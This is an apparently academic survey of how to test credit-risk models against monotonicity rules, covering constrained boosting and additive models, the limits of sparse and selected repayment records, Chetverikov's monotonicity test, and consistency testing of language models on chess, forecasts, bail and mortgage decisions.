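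For the 2016 results, a 95% interval around the best AUC runs from about 0.70 to 0.76. The model with 10 trees has an AUC inside this interval and the lowest violation rate for the credit-score rule. A paired comparison would give a narrower range and might exclude that model. The lender would then probably choose the network with three neurons, which had an AUC of 0.728, unless it cared more about the loan-to-value rule, which that network broke in 3.22% of tests.

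Ying also scored the 2018 loans with boosted models trained on the 2016 loans, which is closer to how a lender uses a model.

| Trees | AUC on 2016 test loans | AUC on 2018 loans | Credit-score violations on 2018 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 0.721 | 0.753 | 1.13% |
| 50 | 0.729 | 0.755 | 18.22% |
| 80 | 0.731 | 0.753 | 33.91% |
| 1,000 | 0.679 | 0.695 | 20.38% |

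The model with 80 trees had an AUC 0.010 higher than the one with 20 on the 2016 loans, but no higher on the later ones. By choosing the model with 20 trees, a lender could have avoided nearly all the violations without losing accuracy on the later loans. This is the best evidence in the thesis for using violations to choose between models, although it comes from one pair of years and one type of model. It doesn't show that low violation rates predict good performance on future loans, since the model with 10 trees had the fewest violations but a slightly lower AUC than the one with 20.

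### What it costs to build the rule in

Instead of training many models and discarding those that break a rule, a lender can train one under a monotonicity constraint. Koklev measured what this costs by training boosted models with and without constraints on five datasets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and a third library, CatBoost. The cost is the relative loss of AUC:

(AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

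The table also gives the relative increase in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted PD and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Unlike the AUC, the Brier score also gets worse if the PDs are too high or too low. Negative values are improvements, and the ranges cover the three libraries. The last column shows the loss of AUC when Koklev reversed the direction of every constraint in XGBoost.

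| Dataset | Features constrained | AUC cost | Brier cost | AUC cost, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% | 21.2% |
| German Credit | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Taiwan Credit | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% | about 4% |

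On the two largest datasets, constraints barely reduce performance. A loss of 0.2% would take an AUC of 0.731 to about 0.730. The loss, especially in the Brier score, is much larger on the Polish data, which concern companies rather than consumers. A lender that uses PDs to set interest rates would notice that loss even if the ranking of borrowers changed little.

Koklev suggests that constraints reduce predictive performance more when they cover many features and the dataset is not large. The Polish models had 41 constraints and were trained on only 7,352 companies, about 350 of which went bankrupt. But the five datasets differ in many other ways, so they can't show which difference matters. The small German dataset also provides little evidence, because its test set has only 300 loans and no loss in performance differs detectably from zero, even with the constraints reversed.

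Neural networks can also follow such rules. In *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, Chen and Ye (2022) gave each feature its own small network, added up the outputs, and penalized any output that moved in the wrong direction during training. They report that this model was as accurate as an ordinary neural network. The penalty doesn't rule out violations, but the additive structure makes them easy to find. As with a simple scorecard, a change to one feature that lowers the total for one applicant lowers it for everyone, so a tester can check every whole-number credit score from 300 to 850 with 551 queries on a single applicant.

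### How the cost depends on the strictness of the rule

How much monotonicity reduces a model's performance also depends on which inputs the rule covers. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) studied 458,913 American Express customers with up to 13 monthly statements each. The unconstrained model used 188 features computed from these statements. When Tan raised features one at a time, the model's score moved in the wrong direction in 9.1% to 15.2% of the tests. This never happened in models with constraints on the tested features. Tan took the expected directions from trends in the data rather than from an expert.

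Tan scored the models with a measure that averages how well they rank customers and how many defaulters they place among the riskiest 4%. The unconstrained model scored 0.783. Keeping only the 87 features with a usable direction, and constraining all of them, lowered the score by about 0.014. Replacing the features with 15 summary scores, a format many lenders already use, lowered it by about 0.090. Much of the loss therefore comes from discarding information that has no fixed direction, not only from constraining the remaining features.

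The volatility of a customer's monthly figures is an example. Suppose a customer owed $100 one month and $500 the next. Raising the first balance to $500 removes the variation. If the model's PD tends to rise with volatility, it may fall even though the customer now owes more. No constraint on the volatility feature prevents this, because higher balances can raise or lower volatility. A lender that wants a rule about monthly balances has to leave the feature out or accept some violations. In Tan's tests on randomly chosen customers, letting the 15 summary scores use volatility without a constraint improved results by about 0.010 on the same measure. To find such violations, a tester must change the monthly balances and recalculate all the features, because changing one feature at a time would miss them.

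Tan also built a model that learns from the monthly figures directly and obeys the rule by design. It keeps a running total of past exposure, such as debts or missed payments:

new total = α × old total + g(this month's exposure).

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old months count for less, and g never falls as exposure rises. A second quantity in the model records the worst month. Raising any month's exposure can't lower either quantity, and the final score never falls when either one rises, so the whole model is monotone.

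The proof fails if α falls as exposure rises. Suppose the old total is 100, and the model keeps 90% of it after a month with an exposure of 10, but only 50% after a month with an exposure of 20. If g leaves the exposure unchanged, the new total is 90 + 10 = 100 in the first case and 50 + 20 = 70 in the second, so higher exposure lowers the total. The proof still holds however α depends on facts outside the rule, such as the national unemployment rate.

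Tan used this freedom to prepare models for a recession, training them on mortgages made up to 2005 and testing them on mortgages from 2007 to 2009, around the financial crisis. When unemployment and house prices controlled how the model weighted past exposure, adding its scores to a standard set of features raised AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 on loans from Freddie Mac and by 0.015 to 0.021 on loans from Fannie Mae, a similar company. Giving the same two economic series to the final model as ordinary inputs lowered AUC on the Fannie Mae loans by 0.002. These gains come from comparing different ways of using the data, so they don't measure how much the constraint reduces performance.

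A companion paper, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026), argues that comparing constrained with unconstrained models is often the wrong test. Many lenders already feed monotone summaries, such as the highest recent balance, into a constrained boosted model. They would be replacing one monotone model with another, so the useful comparison is between two models that both obey the rule. Koklev's figures are more relevant to a lender that is still deciding whether to require the rule.

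### What a constraint guarantees

A constraint that works as intended guarantees that the rule holds for every input, which random tests can't do even when they find no violations. The guarantee applies only to the stated rule and to the part of the system that has the constraint. Two constrained LightGBM models in Sharma and Wehrheim's experiments still broke their rule, so the finished model also needs testing. Tan ran such tests on 11 monotone models and found no violations, as expected from the proof. If a lender calculates features before passing them to the model, the test should start from the original facts about the applicant, because a mistake in the calculation can reverse a rule that the model itself obeys.

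A model can also be monotone in every feature and still break a rule that compares features. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) considers credit data that count how often a borrower was 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late, and 90 or more days late. Raising any of these counts should not lower the PD, but a lender would also expect a longer delay to matter at least as much as a shorter one. If x₁ and x₂ are the counts for 30–59 and 60–89 days, and all else stays equal, this means

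PD(x₁, x₂ + 1) ≥ PD(x₁ + 1, x₂).

A model could add 3 points to the probability of default (PD) for each delay of 30–59 days and 2 points for each delay of 60–89 days. It would obey the rule that more delays of either length must not lower the PD, but break the rule that a longer delay must raise the PD at least as much as a shorter one. A borrower who paid later could then get the better score. The 2023 paper found this kind of violation between these two ranges, and models that prevented it were about as accurate as the others. A tester can check for it by replacing one shorter delay with one longer delay and confirming that the PD does not fall.

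## What sparse repayment records can and cannot confirm

A lender can check a new credit model against the income rule as soon as training ends, before any loan matures, because the check needs no labels. For the same reason, the check cannot show that the rule is true. Every test pair would give the same result even if high earners defaulted more often than low earners. Repayment records can provide some evidence about whether the rule is true, but less than their number suggests.

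### Few borrowers are comparable

To test a model, the tester can invent the second applicant. To test the rule itself, the tester needs two real borrowers. Suppose the rule is that a borrower who is at least as good on every feature must not be riskier. Two borrowers provide evidence about this rule only if one of them is at least as high as the other on all d features. If the features are continuous and independent, the first borrower is higher on all of them with probability (1/2)^d and lower on all of them with the same probability, so

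P(comparable) = 2 · (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

A set of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs.

| Features | Comparable pairs expected among 1,000 borrowers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31,219 |
| 10 | 976 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.0009 |

Ten times as many records give 100 times as many pairs, which makes up for fewer than seven extra features.

The income rule is harder to check because it requires everything except income to be equal, and two borrowers almost never match exactly on 19 continuous features. Suppose the tester accepts a difference of up to a tenth of each feature's range, and the values are evenly spread. Two borrowers are then that close on one feature with probability 0.19, and on all 19 with probability 0.19^19, or about 2 × 10^−14. The lender would need about 10 million borrowers to expect one such pair.

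Real features are correlated. For example, people with higher incomes often have better credit scores, so these figures understate the number of comparable pairs in real data. The tester can also match borrowers on only a few features, but the matched borrowers may then differ in the others.

### Outcomes are noisy

A single comparable pair provides very little evidence of which borrower is riskier. If one borrower has a 2% chance of default and the other 4%, both will repay 94% of the time. When only one defaults, it is the safer borrower in about a third of cases.

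The tester therefore has to compare groups. To distinguish default rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

borrowers. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 borrowers per group, of whom about 23 and 46 would default. For 2% and 2.5% it gives 13,800, and for 2% and 2.2% it gives 80,700. Mistakes in the records add to the noise. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the first figure rises from 1,140 to about 1,540.

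These groups must also be alike in everything but income. If a tester divides five other features into three bands each, there are 243 kinds of borrower. Testing the rule separately for each kind would take about 554,000 borrowers, even if they were spread evenly across the kinds. Pooling the groups takes far fewer, but it tests only whether the rule holds on average, while the expert's rule covers every applicant.

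Finding no difference doesn't confirm the rule either, because the sample may have been too small. To support the rule, the tester can set a margin, such as half a percentage point, and try to show that high earners' default rate exceeds low earners' by no more than that. If both groups really default at 2%, this takes about 9,700 borrowers in each group.

### Lenders see repayment only for the applicants they approve

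Rejected applicants have no repayment outcomes to use as labels. Credit modellers call methods that try to fill in these missing labels *reject inference*. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had approved in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it had approved at random.

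How much this matters for testing a rule depends on how the lender chose. Write X for the recorded features, y for the outcome and a for the decision to approve. If the lender used nothing but X, then

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X),

and applicants with the same features would default at the same rate whether the lender approved or rejected them. The tester can then use the records of approved borrowers as they are, but has none for the kinds of applicant the lender always rejected.

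If the lender also used information that isn't in the records, the repayment records of approved borrowers can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose half of all applicants have savings, and a loan officer asks about savings but doesn't record the answer. The officer approves every high earner but approves low earners only if they have savings.

| Income | Default rate with savings | Without savings | All applicants | Approved applicants |
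|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| High | 1% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

High earners are less likely to default than low earners with the same savings status, but among approved borrowers, high earners default more often. A tester using the approved borrowers' records would wrongly conclude that the income rule is false, and more records of the same kind would make the tester more confident in that conclusion.

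Filling in the missing labels for rejected applicants, known as reject inference, is difficult. Kozodoi and colleagues tested several methods on the borrowers Monedo had approved at random. A model trained only on normally approved borrowers had an AUC of 0.798. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668. Their own method, which labels only some of the rejected applicants, raised it to 0.817. They conclude that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve credit models.

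New labels that come from another model are even less useful for testing a rule. Kozodoi and colleagues produced theirs with logistic regression. As a feature increases, the risk predicted by an ordinary logistic regression can only rise or only fall, so its labels would hide any dip in the true relation between that feature and risk.

Approving some applicants at random avoids the problem, but it is expensive. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved loans defaulted. If a tester split all 1,967 borrowers into two equal groups by income, the test could detect a difference of about six percentage points in their default rates with 80% power.

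### A statistical test of the whole curve

A comparison of two income groups can miss a dip inside one of them. Chetverikov (2012), in *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models*, developed a test that looks for a dip anywhere. The model is

Y = f(X) + ε,

where Y could be 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, X the borrower's income, f(X) the average outcome at that income, and ε the remaining noise. The test asks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that f never falls:

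1. Choose a window of incomes, such as $40,000 to $50,000. For every pair of borrowers in it, subtract the higher earner's outcome from the lower earner's, and add up the results. If f never falls, the expected total is zero or less.
2. Divide the total by its standard error, so that windows with different numbers of borrowers are comparable.
3. Repeat this for many windows and keep the largest result. Narrow windows can catch short dips, while wide ones average out more of the noise.
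4. Simulate data many times from a flat curve with the same amount of noise, and record the largest result each time. Reject the hypothesis if the real result is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

Step 4 uses a flat curve because, among curves that never fall, a flat one is the most likely to produce a large result by chance. This makes the test too cautious if repayment clearly rises over part of the range. Chetverikov therefore leaves windows with a clear rise out of the simulation. In one experiment with 200 observations, this raised the share of dips detected from 67% to 86%.

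The test assumes that the borrowers are independent draws from one population and that f is smooth. Loans made just before a recession may violate independence, because the same shock affects many borrowers at once. The noise must also average zero at every income. This is true by definition if f is the average outcome at each income, but not necessarily if f is meant to show what a higher income would *cause*.

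Detecting a dip in default rates takes a lot of data. In the noisier of Chetverikov's two experiments with a dip, the curve fell by about 0.9 standard deviations of the noise. At 10% significance, the test detected this dip 22% of the time with 100 observations, 51% with 200 and 83% with 500. Default is a yes/no outcome, so a rise in its rate from 2% to 4% is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change in standard deviations, so detecting a dip of this size and the same relative width 83% of the time would take roughly 25,000 loans.

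Borrowers' other features also complicate the test. One option is to compare only borrowers whose other features are nearly equal, but there are few of them. Another is to assume that the other features add the same amount to the outcome at every income. This uses all the data, but if the assumption is false, the test may miss a dip no matter how many records there are.

Chetverikov also sketches a version for data in which some people's outcomes are missing. It corrects for each person's estimated chance of selection, but requires a variable that affects selection without affecting the outcome. For a lender, this might be how strict the loan officer on duty was. A lender that approves loans automatically may have no such variable. On Monedo's data, a related correction raised the AUC only from 0.798 to 0.803.

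Records can more easily show whether a set of rules points in the right direction overall. On the Give Me Some Credit data, Koklev's reversed constraints lowered the AUC far more than constraints in the expected direction did. This result is strong evidence for the six rules as a group, though one of them could still be wrong, or fail for some borrowers.

### When experts and records disagree

The best-known conflict between an expert's rule and the data comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive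 care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on that project's data, covering 14,199 patients, and it learned the same pattern.

A doctor's rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would have flagged all these models. The records contradict the rule, and a larger sample from the same hospitals would contradict it more strongly. But the doctor would be right to insist on the rule, because a hospital that used the model to send asthma patients home would deny them the treatment that had kept such patients alive. In a talk listed as AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that asthma patients have a lower risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

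Although the researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, they decided not to use the neural networks, their most accurate models, because they worried about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. For instance, pregnant patients might also have received extra care. A black-box test would have caught the asthma pattern in the neural networks, but only because someone already knew to write a rule about it.

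Some beliefs held by credit experts have turned out to be wrong. According to FICO's *Dispelling common scoring myths*, lenders once believed that a large amount of unused credit made a borrower risky, but it often indicates lower risk. FICO, whose scores most large US lenders use, gives no figures for this. A test based on the old belief would have reported violations in models that correctly treated unused credit as a sign of lower risk.

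Other relations have no single direction. Credit utilization is the share of a card limit that the borrower is using, and lenders generally treat high utilization as a sign of risk. But myFICO's *Is 0 Greater Than 1 When it Comes to Utilization?* explains that a low positive figure may earn a better score than zero, because zero shows no recent use of credit. This describes how FICO's scores behave, so it is only indirect evidence about how borrowers repay. A lender who accepts it could keep the rule that higher utilization must not improve the score, but apply it only to pairs that start above zero.

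Whether repayment data support a rule about age depends on which outcome the lender records. In *Are Young Borrowers Bad Borrowers?*, Debbaut, Ghent and Kudlyak (2013) found that young borrowers were among the least likely to default seriously on a credit card, although many people expect them to be the riskiest. CU Times (2013) reported from the same research that cardholders aged 40 to 44 were 12% more likely than 19-year-olds to fall more than 90 days behind. Young cardholders, however, were more often 30 to 60 days late. A rule that predicted risk must not rise with age could therefore be right for short delays but wrong for serious ones.

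Selection may also explain part of this result. Richmond Fed (2013) notes that people who get a card early may differ from other borrowers for reasons unrelated to age, and Debbaut and colleagues found that those who choose to get one early default less. In a different dataset of 32,581 loans, Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, observed slightly more defaults among borrowers in their early twenties. A lender should therefore check such a rule against its own product and definition of default.

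### Prediction, cause and fair treatment

An expert who says that a higher income must not lower the score could mean a rule about prediction, cause or fair treatment. The tester needs to know which, because repayment records provide different evidence about each.

As a rule about prediction, the income rule means that among applicants who otherwise look the same to the model, those with higher incomes repay at least as often. Repayment records test this directly, within the limits described above. The asthma rule is false as a prediction, as long as hospitals don't change how they treat patients.

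As a rule about cause, it means that giving someone a higher income would not make them less likely to repay. *Testing Monotonicity of Mean Potential Outcomes in a Continuous Treatment* (2021) tests rules of this kind. Write Y(t) for the outcome a person would have at income t, whatever their actual income. The rule is then

E[Y(t₁) | X = x] ≥ E[Y(t₂) | X = x] whenever t₁ ≥ t₂.

Records show each person's outcome at only one income, so the tester must add assumptions about the others. Chetverikov discusses a pair of assumptions that leads to a testable prediction. The first is that more income never makes any person less likely to repay. The second is that people who actually earn more would, at any given income, repay at least as well on average as people who earn less. For actual incomes v₂ ≥ v₁, it follows that

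E[Y | income v₂] = E[Y(v₂) | income v₂] ≥ E[Y(v₁) | income v₂] ≥ E[Y(v₁) | income v₁] = E[Y | income v₁].

If average repayment falls with income in the records, at least one assumption is false, but the records don't show which. If repayment rises with income, both assumptions may still be false. An experiment could test the assumptions separately, but lenders can't assign incomes at random, just as doctors can't withhold intensive care to measure the effect of asthma.

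As a rule about fair treatment, the income rule means no applicant should lose a loan by earning more, whatever the records show. An expert may change a model because of beliefs about the facts or views about fairness. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for editing models to reflect human knowledge and values. In one example, its users removed the effect of asthma from a pneumonia model, so that it predicted an average risk for patients with asthma. The paper calls this edit conservative because one could argue for predicting an above-average risk.

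### How to read a violation

Suppose again that a model lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repayment from 94% to 91% when their income rises from $40,000 to $45,000. The tester can look for evidence to distinguish between four explanations, starting with those that can be tested without new labels.

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Linked features | The violation disappears when the tester also changes the features that depend on income |
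| Chance fitting | The dip moves or disappears when the developer retrains the model on other samples |
| Wrong rule | The dip remains, and enough comparable borrowers show it in their repayment records |
| Model error | The dip remains, but comparable borrowers with higher incomes repay at least as often |

Linked features include the debt-to-income ratio and the interest rate. The tester should also check whether any value is a code rather than a measurement. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that it was assumed to be normal. Raising the rate from 0 to 30 therefore changes a probably healthy patient into one with a dangerously slow heart, and the predicted risk should rise. A credit file that records a missing income as 0 causes the same problem.

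A developer can check for chance fitting by retraining the model on different random samples of the data and seeing how much the curve varies. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times for the effect of age on pneumonia deaths. The predicted risk dropped above age 100, but they attributed the drop to overfitting because there were very few patients that old and the curve varied widely between samples. A small jump at age 67 varied much less, and they thought it might be real, perhaps because many people had retired at about 65. They were unsure about another jump at 86 and suggested training on a new sample. A tester with only black-box access can't retrain the model, but can ask the lender how many training records lie near the dip.

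A dip that persists after retraining can still be wrong. The asthma pattern would appear in nearly every sample, because it comes from how hospitals treated patients. Likewise, a pattern that comes from how a lender approved applicants will persist as long as all the samples come from approved borrowers.

The tester needs repayment records to tell whether the rule or the model is wrong. A fall in the repayment rate from 94% to 91% is a rise in the default rate from 6% to 9%, and detecting it takes about 1,200 comparable borrowers at each income. If the lender has that many and their records also show the dip, the rule is probably wrong as a prediction for borrowers like these, unless unrecorded reasons for approval explain the result. If the records clearly show the opposite, the model is wrong.

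Most lenders will not have 1,200 comparable borrowers at each of two nearby incomes, so they often have to decide without knowing which explanation is right. Koklev's results suggest that a lender with plenty of data can enforce the usual rules with little loss of overall accuracy. But overall accuracy can stay high even when a rule is wrong for a small group. If the decision matters enough, the lender can approve some applicants near the dip at random and wait for their loans to mature.

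## Experiments on language models

A lender can also describe an applicant in words and ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, for a decision. A tester can check the program like any other model, by changing one fact about the applicant and comparing the answers, but both steps are less reliable when the inputs and outputs are text.

### What changes when the input is text

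In a table, a tester can raise an applicant's income by changing one number. A written application may give both a yearly and a monthly income, and the tester has to change both or the two figures will conflict.

Many rules for text require rewording an input without changing its meaning, but automatic rewording can change the meaning by mistake. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe a program that adds spelling mistakes, which turned a question about the capital of Chile into one about the "apitpul" of Chile. A model could reasonably answer that differently. Some changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, are harmless in one task but not in another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" makes no difference to a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" may make a film review more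 positive.

Outputs also vary between runs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable word. But Zheng and colleagues explain that answers can differ even then, because of details in the software and hardware.

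The tester must then decide whether two answers agree. "Unknown" and "the text does not say" mean the same thing, but a program that compares them letter by letter would report a violation. Cho and colleagues therefore used a small language model to score how similar two answers were in meaning, and treated scores above 0.8 as agreement. The scoring model also makes mistakes, so a reported violation may come from the rewording, chance, a scoring error or a real fault in the model being tested.

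### A rule about an average

Suppose a language model approves an applicant in 80% of runs at an income of $40,000 and in 85% of runs at $45,000. The higher income helps, as the rule requires. But if the tester runs each version once, the model will approve the applicant at the lower income and reject them at the higher one 12% of the time (0.80 × 0.15). Even if the tester runs the same $40,000 application twice, the model will approve it and then reject it 16% of the time (0.80 × 0.20).

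The rule therefore has to be about averages over many runs:

E[M(x)] ≤ E[M(x′)].

Estimating these averages can take many queries. Suppose the true approval rate falls from 85% at the lower income to 80% at the higher one. Detecting this fall with 80% power takes about 900 runs at each income, by the formula used for default rates in the previous section.

Testing a model's scores usually takes fewer runs than testing its decisions. Suppose a higher income raises the average score from 91 to 92, and individual scores at each income follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the tester runs the model once at each income, the higher income will get the lower score 36% of the time. If the tester averages ten runs at each income, this happens 13% of the time, and with 100 runs it almost never happens.

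The right summary of repeated runs depends on how the lender uses the model. Suppose the model approves an applicant with the lower income in 85% of runs and one with the higher income in 80%. It passes a test based on majority votes, because it approves each applicant in most runs. That test suits a lender that takes a majority vote over many runs. If the lender runs the model once per applicant, the higher earner has a worse chance of getting a loan, and only a test of the averages can detect this.

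The wording of the request can also matter. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) examines how often a model returns each risk class for one borrower across several wordings and temperatures. The borrower's debt payments take 40% of income, and the request defines 30% to 50% as medium risk, so the correct answer is medium risk.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

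In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for faults in models whose answers people can't easily grade. They chose rules that correct answers must obey, so any violation proves an error.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, which is not a language model but a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it should not change the rating. In a test of 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 19.1% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.08%. In one position, rotating the board changed the program's estimate of White's chance of winning from 1% to 71%.

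As with the credit models, a directed search found more violations than random tests. When Leela analysed each position more deeply, 0.01% of random positions produced a change of more than 0.5. A search that repeatedly altered positions to make the change larger raised that share to 0.4%.

Fluri and colleagues then tested two language models from early 2023 on questions about the future. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. The table shows how often each model's answers produced a strong violation, which is a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

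| Rule | Tests | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the probability | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years move in the only possible direction | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Probabilities of two events obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

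The third rule is monotonicity. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall, and the men's 100-metre record can't get slower. Each test asked for forecasts for five different years between 2025 and 2040. The violation score was (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the years. If a model puts two neighbouring years in the wrong order and gets the rest right, ρ is 0.9 and the score is only 0.05. The table therefore counts only forecasts that were badly out of order, and the share that broke the rule at all could be higher.

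Chance explains only a small part of these results. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times in the same words, 6% of tests produced strong violations, compared with about 30% when they used four different wordings. The models tested are now more than three years old, and GPT-4 was already much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on every rule except the last.

The experiment closest to lending concerned bail. GPT-3.5-turbo read short descriptions of 1,560 defendants from the COMPAS data and decided whether each should be released. Fluri and colleagues then made ten versions of each defendant, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one, to test the rule that a worse record should never help. At a temperature of zero, the model broke this rule for 78 defendants (5%). Most of these cases involved an answer of "undecided", and the decision flipped between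 yes and no in only ten cases (0.6%). Because each defendant had ten test pairs, the violation rate per pair could be as low as 0.5%.

Earlier studies had asked models whether a defendant would commit another crime. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because they wanted to test a rule about fair treatment rather than prediction. An extra past crime could conceivably go with a lower risk of reoffending, but releasing someone *because* of an extra crime is plainly unfair.

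### How many reported violations are real

Cho and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 36 rules, four tasks and three models: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, a smaller open model. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two things in a text.

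Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, describe one violation. In the passage, a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and the question was which features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", which was correct because the passage didn't name any. After the tester added extra spaces to the text, the model answered "cirque".

In 561,267 tests, the models broke the rules 18% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the rule, and from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2.

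Cho and colleagues then checked more than 900 of the reported violations by hand and judged 62% to be genuine and 38% to be false alarms. If the same share of all reported violations were genuine, the models would have broken the rules in about 11% of tests. This figure is rough because the sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and rule, regardless of how many violations each had produced. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task.

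Faulty rewording was the most common cause. The judge caused others, for example by failing to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. Some questions also had several correct answers. For example, a model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I could answer "son" one time and "successor" the next.

Repeating a test does not remove the false alarms caused by rewording. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests until each had ten results. They found that 21% of the violations they had judged genuine occurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty rewording. These false alarms recurred more often because the same bad input went into every run. A tester who keeps only the violations that always recur would therefore keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the genuine violations. Removing the false alarms requires someone to check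 the reworded inputs.

The datasets had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also compare the rules with ordinary grading. In about 11% of tests, the model broke a rule although its original answer was correct, so grading that answer would not have revealed the problem. In about 27%, the original answer was wrong but the model passed, often because it made a similar mistake on both versions.

### Consistency in current models

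The models of late 2026 are far more accurate, but small changes to a question can still make them fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

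The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. The real figure was higher because errors were concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times, so asking it the same question again rarely changed the result. Asking a related question was more informative, because among the 12 best models, failing one question in a set only weakly predicted failing the others. For models like these, a tester with a limited number of queries will probably find more faults by varying the case than by repeating it.

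Another AI model graded the answers, but it had a short reference answer or a list of criteria for each question. When Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct, though it could share some of the grader's mistakes. This rate is far below the 38% of false alarms in Cho and colleagues' experiment, where the judge had no reference answer and had to compare two outputs.

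These scores don't predict how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Most of the errors came from misreading pictures, and on the text-only sets the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when its reasoning was set to low, so a lender that uses a cheaper setting has to test the model at that setting.

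### Language models as loan assessors

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), of the Bank of England, write in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models usually predict default less well than established credit models when the data come in a table. Lenders are interested in language models partly because they can extract information from text. Tripathy and Buckmann gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Google's open model Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters). The two applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans.

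As expected, the approval rate rose steadily with credit score above about 600. This is weaker evidence than a test with pairs, because each rate is an average over many applications in the same score range. The average can rise even if some applicants would lose their approval by improving their score. An earlier version of the same model, not yet trained to follow instructions, approved every application, so it passed the credit-score rule trivially.

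The names made almost no difference. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It approved only the white applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black applicant in 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Tripathy and Buckmann included income, loan size and the loan-to-value ratio in the applications, but used them only as statistical controls and did not report whether approval moved in the right direction with each. The other lending experiments described here also focus on race and similar traits, so they don't show whether language models' decisions fit the income rule or a similar rule about debt.

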